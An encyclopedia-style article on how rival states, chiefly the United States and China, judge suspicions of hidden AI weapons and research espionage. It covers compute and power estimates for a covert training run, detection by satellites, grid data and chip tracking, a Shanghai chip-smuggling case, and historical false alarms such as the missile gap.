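# Suspicions of hidden AI weapons and research espionage between rival states

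## The two suspicions and why AI invites them

States that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to hold two suspicions about each other. One is that the rival secretly has, or will soon have, an AI system powerful enough to decide the contest. The other is that the rival's agents are working inside one's own laboratories and universities. Either suspicion may be right, but a mistaken one can still do harm because governments act on it by closing laboratories, turning away foreign researchers, cutting off trade in chips or speeding up their own programmes.

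Most current cases concern the United States and China, and both sides openly accuse each other of spying. On 17 May 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, which oversees the country's intelligence and secret police, announced that foreign services were targeting its AI, semiconductors and rare earths through phishing, dark-web deals and recruited insiders. *陸國安部示警境外滲透竊密加劇 點名稀土、AI是主目標*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (UDN), names no laboratory or specific case. UDN's companion piece, *諜戰升溫 陸稱稀土、AI遭竊密 美英反控 北京才是最大間諜*, reports that American and British security services, in turn, describe Chinese espionage as unprecedented in scale, and that Western governments say Beijing emphasizes foreign spying to distract from its own.

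The charge of a hidden weapon is vaguer. Officials and journalists usually point to something visible and warn about what it may hide. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions leaked technical documents that "appeared to show" a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and potentially for training AI to help. The documents are worth investigating, but they are far from proof of a weapon that could win a war.

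### The terms

A *covert programme* is a weapons or AI effort whose existence, size or purpose a state hides from its rivals. The Soviet Union ran one in germ weapons for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Even a data centre in plain view is part of a covert programme if the state lies about its purpose. A *decisive capability* is a technology that would let its first owner overpower or coerce rivals before they could respond. An AI system that could shut down a rival's power grid and military communications in a single night might qualify. This definition is hard to meet. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it still could not dictate terms to Moscow.

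*Infiltration* means gaining inside access to a research body through recruited or planted staff, concealed funding or intrusion into its networks. The standard example is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. *Dual-use research* is research whose results serve both civilian and military or intelligence purposes. Finding software flaws is an especially clear example, since the same discovery lets the maker repair the product and lets an intruder break into it. Martin reports a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An outsider would want to know whether they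 were doing coursework, committing a crime or working for the state.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. *Compute* is the processing power used to train or run AI models, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model without asking the laboratory.

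A *security dilemma* is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and in 1978 Robert Jervis explained that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when a rival cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

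Claude Mythos shows how badly AI can do on the second count. Anthropic held the model back from general release. Instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, it gave a variant to a consortium of dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could find and close holes in software before attackers did. The United States can accurately describe this as a repair campaign, but China can just as accurately say that a consortium whose best-known members are all American now has a tool for finding holes in software that China also runs.

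### Why AI is harder to read than missiles

Missiles are fairly easy to interpret because satellites can photograph silos, test flights reveal a missile's range, and nobody builds silos for commercial purposes. Observers have much less evidence to go on when they assess a rival state's AI.

One reason AI invites suspicion is that civilian firms build it. The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026), an opinion piece, contrasts AI with the hydrogen bomb, which states built, and estimates that the seven largest American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI this year. Only the American military budget is bigger. A rival learns something about a state's intentions when that state doubles its spending on missiles. Company spending on data centres is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the companies expect customers, who may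 include the military. The rival also can't easily tell where the company ends and the state begins. China requires public AI services to pass a government security review before launch, and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at a White House lunch in September 2026. Each government can call its own arrangement prudent regulation and see the other's as a state directing its arms makers.

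Rivals can't tell from the chips what they will be used for, either. The same processor can answer shoppers' questions or pick out bombing targets, and a buyer's declared purpose does not bind anyone after delivery. Washington restricts sales of its best chips to China for this reason, though it licenses some, including the H200. The restrictions in turn make China suspicious. Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that China worries that "security" may serve as a tool to restrict its technological development.

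AI also invites suspicion because models can be copied. Unlike the theft of a missile, the theft of model weights leaves nothing missing, so the owner may not know it happened. This links the two suspicions, because a successful infiltration could give a rival a capability that it never had to build and that no observer saw it building. The thief would still need compute to run the model, and the copy would become outdated as the owner trained better ones.

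Finally, outsiders cannot see what a model can do. Power lines and chip purchases give them some idea of the size of an effort, but not of whether the model writes advertisements or breaks into power stations. They learned about Mythos' abilities largely from Anthropic. For OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) cites a score of 85.6% on what it calls an internal benchmark. A foreign intelligence service has to decide whether to believe such figures, knowing that companies like to look impressive. Even the developer can be slow to learn what its own systems have done. The Jakarta Post mentions an Anthropic breach in January that nobody noticed until August.

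### How secrecy and spying feed each other

Suppose two states, neither of which plans to attack the other.

1. The first state fears that spies are after its AI research. It vets staff, stops publishing its methods and keeps its best model inside the building.
2. The rival used to learn a good deal from the papers and the public models. Now it sees less, and it cannot tell a laboratory hiding from thieves from a laboratory hiding a weapon. It prepares for the weapon.
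3. Its intelligence service therefore gets orders to find out, which means more recruited insiders and more network intrusions.
4. The first state catches some of them. The spies were real after all, so it locks more doors, and the rival has even less to look at than before.

Meanwhile the rival is protecting its own laboratories, and the same sequence runs in the other direction.

A mistake about evidence at the fourth step keeps this going. A caught spy is good evidence that the rival wants to know something, but poor evidence of why. A state preparing a surprise attack would send spies, and so would a frightened state looking for reassurance that no attack was coming. The number of arrests is also a weak guide to the amount of spying, because it depends on how hard the police are looking. A service that doubles its spy-catchers may well double its arrests while the spying stays the same.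 If there are no arrests, a worried official can still conclude that the spies must be very good, so suspicion can grow whether or not anyone is caught.

Publicity about caught spies then spreads the fear to everyone else. Wang (2026), in *警惕间谍网络勾连窃密陷阱！案件剖析“间谍想要什么”*, relays three cases from the Ministry of State Security, none of them about AI. A student photographed the surroundings of a border garrison for a supposed map-software company. A worker on a classified construction site sent videos and coordinates to an online admirer. An unemployed man refused to photograph military targets but sent hundreds of pictures of roads, bridges and stations after his contact assured him that they were all public anyway. The ministry concludes from the third case that harmless public pictures become intelligence once someone pieces enough of them together. That may well be true, but it is hard to see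 why the same reasoning wouldn't make nearly every research paper sensitive too. Wang names no foreign country and gives only the ministry's side. American prosecutions of engineers for stealing AI technology presumably feed the same fear in the United States, though those indictments are also only accusations until a court rules.

Public evidence supports some parts of this loop better than others. Both the fear and the calls for secrecy are on record. The ministry's statement of May 2026, for example, made the heads of companies and public institutions personally responsible for guarding secrets. But only an intelligence service itself knows whether it stepped up its spying because a foreign laboratory had become more secretive. The loop is plausible, but that causal link remains a guess.

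Openness does not easily end the cycle of suspicion. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, but Martin notes that analysts see this partly as an effort to spread Chinese technology and shape standards abroad. Rivals also learn nothing about a laboratory's unpublished models from its published ones.

### What Chen Yixin alleged, and what he did not

Chinese officials share these suspicions. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He listed six areas of risk: political security, the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, larger-scale spying and leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, social governance, and the changing character of war.

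Under the second heading, Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the Chinese text, reproduced in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he treated the two models as signs that AI had reached a stage where it makes finding software flaws and writing malware markedly more efficient and easier to turn into weapons. He added that "some countries and organizations" could now carry out complex hacking quickly and in bulk, and that this put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk.

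This is a claim about capability, and not an eccentric one. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking partners, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. (Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, though Martin adds that attacks have not risen in proportion.)

According to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, Chen did allege elsewhere in the article that hostile forces were using AI-generated material to wage a war of opinion against China, and that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to gather state, commercial and personal data. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he also accused unnamed countries of invoking national security to keep advanced technology from others. The press accounts do not identify an agency, date or victim for the alleged spying.

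Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China, and Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, notes that he gave no example of an attack. In the reported text, he does not accuse Washington of a covert programme; both models were public knowledge, and he attributed them to American companies. He also did not mention China's own offensive cyber operations. Western researchers have repeatedly attributed such operations to Beijing, which routinely denies them.

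Within days, news reports blurred the distinction between what foreign agencies could do with AI and what they were already doing. Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, an Egyptian report drawing on AFP, opens by saying that Chen accused foreign services and hostile forces of using AI to breach vital infrastructure in China, whereas the Chinese passage describes a serious risk to that infrastructure. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* errs, if anything, in the other direction. It says AI "could strengthen" foreign agencies' data collection, while other reports say the agencies are already using AI for this.

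Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom World Journal quotes from the New York Times, takes the article to mean that Beijing regards foreign AI models as a direct threat and will treat talks on AI safety as a contest. That reading seems fair but may be incomplete. Much of the article explains Xi Jinping's statements on AI and sets tasks for Chinese agencies, so the ministry may also be using it to claim a role in domestic policy.

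Either way, he proposed, among other remedies, closer monitoring of AI development and a harder push for home-grown chips. On the American side, Mint reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that democracies should keep their lead and backing limits on chip exports to China. President Trump, asked about a coordinated slowdown, said of that lead, "frankly I want to keep it that way." Each position makes sense as self-protection but also gives the other side a reason to hurry.

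### Six questions, in order

Someone who has to act on such a suspicion can save a lot of work by asking the questions in the right order, because an early answer may make a later question unnecessary.

1. *Is the accusation physically plausible?* A serious AI programme needs chips, electricity and skilled people. If the rival could not have got them, the accusation fails here.
2. *How likely is it?* Plenty of things are possible and false, and earlier accusations of the same kind have a record.
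3. *Has anyone got in?* This needs its own evidence, because a rival can have spies without a secret weapon and a secret weapon without spies.
4. *What should be protected?* Locking up everything slows one's own science and feeds the rival's fears.
5. *How should the state respond?* Racing, sabotage and restraint pay off differently depending on what the rival believes and does.
6. *What could the two sides check jointly?* Such checking is called *verification*: agreed procedures by which one state checks that another keeps a commitment. There is little to build on so far. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* no written statement from the meeting included it.

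## What a hidden AI programme would need and what would reveal it

To investigate a claim that a rival has a secret AI weapon, investigators must first work out what the weapon would take to build. A frontier model requires a building, money, chips, electricity and skilled people, and its owner will eventually want to test or use it. Investigators can look for each of these.

### One training run as a yardstick

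Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and that number determines most of the other requirements. Suppose the rival plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), fifty times the figure of about 10²⁵ that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave for the most powerful models of 2024. Suppose also that it has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another, so this example uses 40% of that rate.

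- 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ per second = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this many chips would draw about 130 megawatts (MW) of power. Over 145 days, the site would use about 450 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Their report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group.

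A power demand of 130 MW is large for a single building but modest for the AI industry in 2026. A September 2026 ranking of AI data centres by the research group Epoch AI put the largest one in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, roughly seven times as much. Naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart, so a reactor of the kind used in large warships could power the whole site without the public grid. The need for electricity therefore doesn't rule out a covert programme in either the United States or China.

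Cost doesn't rule out a hidden programme either. In May 2025 a Shanghai company imported servers, apparently with chips of the H100's generation, at about $264,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. At that price the example's 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would cost $3.3 billion, excluding construction. That is less than half a percent of what the seven largest American technology companies plan to spend on AI this year.

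The people are harder to replace than the money. The project needs researchers who have trained large models before, and there are few of them. It also needs technicians on site throughout, because large training runs still take a lot of hands-on maintenance. The builders, suppliers and guards it needs may not know what the site is for, but they know it exists.

Testing is the requirement least likely to reveal the programme. Missile tests involve flights that rivals can detect, but a team can test a hacking model on copies of the target's software inside a closed network. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the effects of a forbidden deployment may not become evident until it has done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

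A full programme would need more chips than the single run in this example, because developers also need them for experiments, failed runs and using the finished model. However, any given run keeps needing less hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips do this kind of arithmetic roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 40,000 of them would finish in the same 145 days. Each draws more power than an H100, so total power would fall less steeply than the number of chips, to perhaps 75 or 80 MW.

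Better training methods cut the requirement again. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, training an equally capable model would take an eighth of the computation, which would need 12,500 H100s drawing about 16 MW, or 5,000 Blackwell Ultras drawing about 10 MW. A site of that size is much easier to hide. But the leading models would also have improved by then, so a model that might have been decisive three years earlier could be ordinary.

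### What each kind of search can see

States already have several ways to look for such a project without the rival's consent. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how much harder a site is to detect as it gets smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's actual chips. The first three columns of the table below use their figures, except that the power estimate in the top row comes from Scher and Thiergart. The last column applies the arithmetic from the example.

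| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to finish the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | large arrays of cooling towers | 145 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water chillers, odd on so small a building | 4 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 40 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 400 years |

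The sites in the bottom two rows are very hard to spot and, on their own, useless for a run of this size.

Satellites are good at detecting the signs in the top two rows of the table. Cameras can pick out the cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect the heat, since nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. Wasil and colleagues call infrared particularly promising for concealed sites because heat is difficult to mask. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable above 10 MW, though the evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But even a perfect image shows only that a building uses a lot of electricity, not what it computes.

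Analysts can also study the power grid. A data centre draws electricity at nearly the same rate day and night, whereas an office uses less in the evening. If analysts can measure a site's consumption, they can estimate roughly the most computing it could have done. A site with the example's chips that used 45 gigawatt-hours could have done at most a tenth of the example run. However, other businesses also run around the clock. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW, and certain factories have the same flat pattern. A rival's utility also won't hand over its records. Wasil and colleagues assume that a state would have to get them through espionage, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in them.

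Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. The supply chain is unusually narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. In principle, supply-chain records should show where the chips went.

In practice they lose track after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Only about 300,000 of these appear in indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest are inferred to have been smuggled undetected. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and it reports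 that sellers use overseas shell companies and mislabelled shipments. Customs records are wrong when the labels are wrong, and they also miss chips that China makes itself or that never enter the country. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

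Although these figures are patchy, we can use them to judge whether an accusation is plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total compute, which puts the total at about two million H100-equivalents. The example run would use 5% of that total, so a hidden run of this size in China is possible. A Chinese official could also reasonably consider one possible in the United States, where a single known site could power seven such runs.

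Financial filings can reveal activity too small for satellites to detect. Companies borrow against their hardware, insure it and report it to regulators, and banks report suspicious payments. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Shell companies can defeat this kind of search, and a ministry that buys chips from a secret budget can avoid leaving a loan record because it doesn't need to borrow.

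Of the methods discussed here, only human sources can plausibly reveal what a project is for, because an engineer inside knows what the model does. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood technical collection with noise and disinformation and so make human sources more important. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about companies that might automate AI research in secret, acknowledges that a leak becomes more likely as more people know. But a state can keep the team small and watch it closely. Wasil and colleagues concede that rewards for whistleblowers do little good if the government can physically stop employees from reaching anyone. Intelligence agencies don't publish their success rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how often human sources succeed.

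What researchers publish and where they work may also reveal a hidden programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. The same inference is much weaker for AI, because companies now keep their methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons. A well-known researcher who stops publishing may have joined a weapons programme or a start-up. Only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work. Suppliers may be a better source of evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and that the firms selling them keep documents and make public statements.

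Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using only open sources, had located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so a wider search would find more.

### The Shanghai rack

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips, which no satellite could have detected, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times carried the report, and The Business Times ran it as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

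A company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Its collateral was a GB300 NVL72, a two-metre rack that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan and showed a model name matching this type of rack. When Bloomberg asked who had bought the rack and when, Gigabyte declined to say and stated that it complies with the law.

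A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, had also described a Blackwell product, a GB200 server, at the same site in a filing when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The lender was a leasing company that belongs to a local government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with older H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes the servers harder to trace. In May 2025, Kezhan had received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers, and the unit price was far too high for a storage chassis.

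These documents are strong evidence that restricted chips reached China. Exporting Blackwell chips there without an American licence has always been illegal, and President Trump has said he does not want China to have them for now. Bloomberg checked the paperwork but not the rack, and a borrower could pledge hardware it doesn't have. But the serial number was genuine and belonged to the right model, and a different firm had separately reported Blackwell hardware at the same address. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said such racks were too big to smuggle. A week after the report, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

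The filings do not show who diverted the rack. Hardware of this kind often passes through several intermediaries before it is installed. Suspicion has fallen on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States has been investigating since 2024 and put on a trade blacklist in November. American officials suspect its founder, Alice Huang, of ties to Chinese intelligence. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and calls the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware to the site. Nvidia's chief said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company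 could stop smuggling alone.

The filings are weaker still as evidence of a covert programme. One rack of 72 Blackwell Ultras is equivalent to about 180 H100s, so the example run would need about 555 such racks, and a single rack would take about 220 years to finish it. Even if Kezhan's GB200 server was also a full rack and its 32 H200 servers held eight chips each, the total would be only about 600 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the computing power in the example.

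How the discovery was made also counts against a secret weapon. A state hiding a decisive project would be unlikely to let a contractor mortgage the machines and have their serial numbers filed with a regulator. The documents look much more like those of a business that needed credit. They do suggest that some lenders with government ties knew restricted hardware was coming in and didn't mind, which supports the separate but serious charge that officials tolerated smuggling.

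Local media say the site could house up to 800,000 servers. At eight AI chips per server, it would hold 6.4 million chips, nearly a third of the world's stock by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, and draw more than 8,000 MW. So the figure is either sales talk or a count of much smaller machines. With one H100-class chip per server, the site would draw about 1,000 MW and be comparable to Colossus 2. Bloomberg adds that the planned ratio of processing power to energy would be very hard to reach with Chinese chips. This suggests the operators hope to use foreign chips, but the filings show only a tiny fraction of the hardware they would need.

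On 9 November, Bloomberg described a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's shipments and what Nvidia reported to the American authorities, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian news report with a timeline of the affair. If these were H100s and all stood in one place, they could do the example run in about 290 days, but a gap in the records doesn't show that either was the case. If the gap is real, finding those chips would reveal more about whether China has a covert programme than tracing another single rack.

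### Why the physical signs are getting weaker

The example assumes that the rival puts 100,000 chips in one place. Developers have usually done so because the chips must constantly exchange updates during training, which takes very fast connections. The need for such connections is falling. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method for training across several data centres with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. This result doesn't prove that a frontier run would work this way, but Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

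Twenty sites of about 6.5 MW each would match the example, and each would be below the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The programme would still need 100,000 chips, 130 MW and the money to pay for them, and it would have twenty sets of technicians and suppliers who might talk. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery in a given year, independently of the others, investigators would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that year. But that site might look like an ordinary small data centre, with no sign of the other nineteen. Spreading training across more sites therefore weakens the search for chips less than the search for buildings.

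Some analysts worry about exotic sites, but these have their own drawbacks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could host a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents only under demanding conditions. The biggest obstacle is maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water. Such a site would probably be much harder to detect once finished, according to the paper, although maintenance might still reveal it.

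Theft is a more serious problem, because a state that copies a rival's model weights avoids the training run and its physical signs. Running the copy for a small team of hackers takes far less hardware than training does. Nvidia designs racks like the one in Shanghai to run very large models, so a rack that could not train a frontier model in two centuries might well be enough to run a stolen one. The size of a state's data centres therefore doesn't show what it can do if it has also stolen a model from someone else's laboratory.

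A state may find it simpler to hide what a known site does than to hide a site. Public rankings list Colossus 2 and many other data centres in the United States and China. The example run would use about a seventh of Colossus 2's power, and satellite images would show the same building and the same heat whether that seventh was serving customers or training a cyberweapon. American analysts can't tell from these images what a cloud company in China is computing for the army, and Chinese analysts have the same trouble with American companies that hold defence contracts.

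Finding covert projects takes different methods from checking how declared chips are used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check that states are keeping to limits on research, groups the two kinds of method separately. Satellites, grid data and supply records mostly help to find covert projects. For declared chips, Scher and Thiergart considered whether outsiders could tell what kind of work a site was doing from measurements such as its power use, and thought this would probably be difficult if the state was trying to mislead them. That leaves human sources and intercepted messages, unless the rival agrees to inspections or to checks built into the chips.

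### How much a state could hide, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden site. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as a 100,000-chip site would need, but the missing chips are unlikely to all belong to one owner. Allowing for deliberate concealment, they think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They acknowledge large uncertainty about concealment, and they don't estimate how likely a search would be to succeed or how long it would take.

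The length of a project matters because a longer one gives a rival more time to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 20% chance each year of discovering a given hidden site. The chance of discovery during the 145-day example run would be about 8%. If two years of equally visible construction came first, the chance would rise to about 41%. Over ten years it would reach 89%. At these odds, the state would probably find a project that needed a decade, but not one that needed only a single good run.

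The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, believes that a covert programme would be slow, at least under the agreement it proposes. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, the United States and China locate nearly all their AI chips and move them to data centres that each can audit. The group also estimated how much computing power China could keep back if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. According to a reader's comment on the group's post about further research for *Plan A*, the estimate was between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

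1.5 million is a frightening number in absolute terms, enough for fifteen of the example runs at once. The group is less alarmed because the scenario is set some years ahead, when the world would have well over 100 million H100-equivalents. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that, on that basis, a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The blog's author contributed some writing to the scenario, so this friendly summary is not an independent check.

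The estimate depends heavily on the United States carrying out the plan competently and on both countries opening their customer records and letting auditors into chip factories. It also concerns *unambiguous* evidence, so there could still be years of partial evidence and argument. In the comments under the post, one respondent conceded that training methods would spread to covert projects but argued that compute would not. A commenter then asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing the methods that everyone else had agreed to give up. Another weakness is that the plan relies to some extent on the two sides eventually agreeing whether they can prevent the theft of model weights. The group lists this as an open question, along with how much a covert project could gain by distillation, which is training its own model on the answers of a better one. According to the post, team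 members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

None of these measures exist in 2026. Without them, a state could probably hide a larger share of its chips than the group estimates. The state could also do secret work in its known data centres. The plan's auditors are supposed to prevent this, and an estimate of hidden chips would not include the chips used for it.

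## Weighing an accusation against the record of past ones

Investigators can count a rival's chips and megawatts to establish that it could be running a covert programme. Anyone judging an accusation must then estimate how likely it is that the programme exists, and revise the estimate as reports come in. One way to do this has six steps.

1. *State the claim exactly.* "China has a secret AI weapon" might mean that a Chinese company trains models on smuggled chips, that the army is building a hacking tool, or that Beijing is close to a decisive capability. Good evidence for the smuggled chips may be no evidence at all for the decisive capability.
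2. *List the rival explanations.* These are all the other things that would have produced the same evidence.
3. *Trace each report to its source.* Ten newspapers that quote one official amount to one report.
4. *Ask who gains if people believe the claim*, and who gains if they believe the denial.
5. *Start from past cases.* Before looking at the new evidence, ask how accusations of this kind have usually turned out.
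6. *Update.* Ask how much likelier each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

### Alarms that were false or overstated

Fear of a German atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists and its army started a nuclear project that year. But in 1942 the army concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to small-scale research on reactors.

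The Americans took more than two years to become confident that Germany had no atomic bomb and was nowhere near one. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, reached that conclusion from the papers. In April 1945 the team found the main German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

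Correcting a false alarm does not necessarily stop the programme it started. Work on the American bomb continued after papers found in Strasbourg indicated that Germany was not close to having one. Some officers suspected at first that the Germans had planted the papers, but the project had also acquired other purposes. Its overseers had discussed the Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943, they had spent close to $2 billion by the summer of 1945, and some officials expected the bomb to strengthen their hand against Moscow. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

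The "missile gap" was an overestimate of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. American intelligence estimates of 1957 and 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have about 100 such missiles around 1960 and 500 by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap in 1960. As late as June 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for a higher figure. After studying new photographs from the Corona spy satellites, analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 on 21 September 1961. Even that was too high, since historians now count four operational launchers at the main base, Plesetsk.

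Analysts had calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A rival's boasts therefore need tracing and checking as much as an enemy's accusations do. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union, which had been behind, worked hard to catch up.

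In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case on biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The Germans passed almost a hundred reports of his claims to the Americans but did not let them question him. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described such laboratories, but nearly all the detail came from Curveball. American defence intelligence had labelled one of the other three sources a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning never reached the people preparing the speech.

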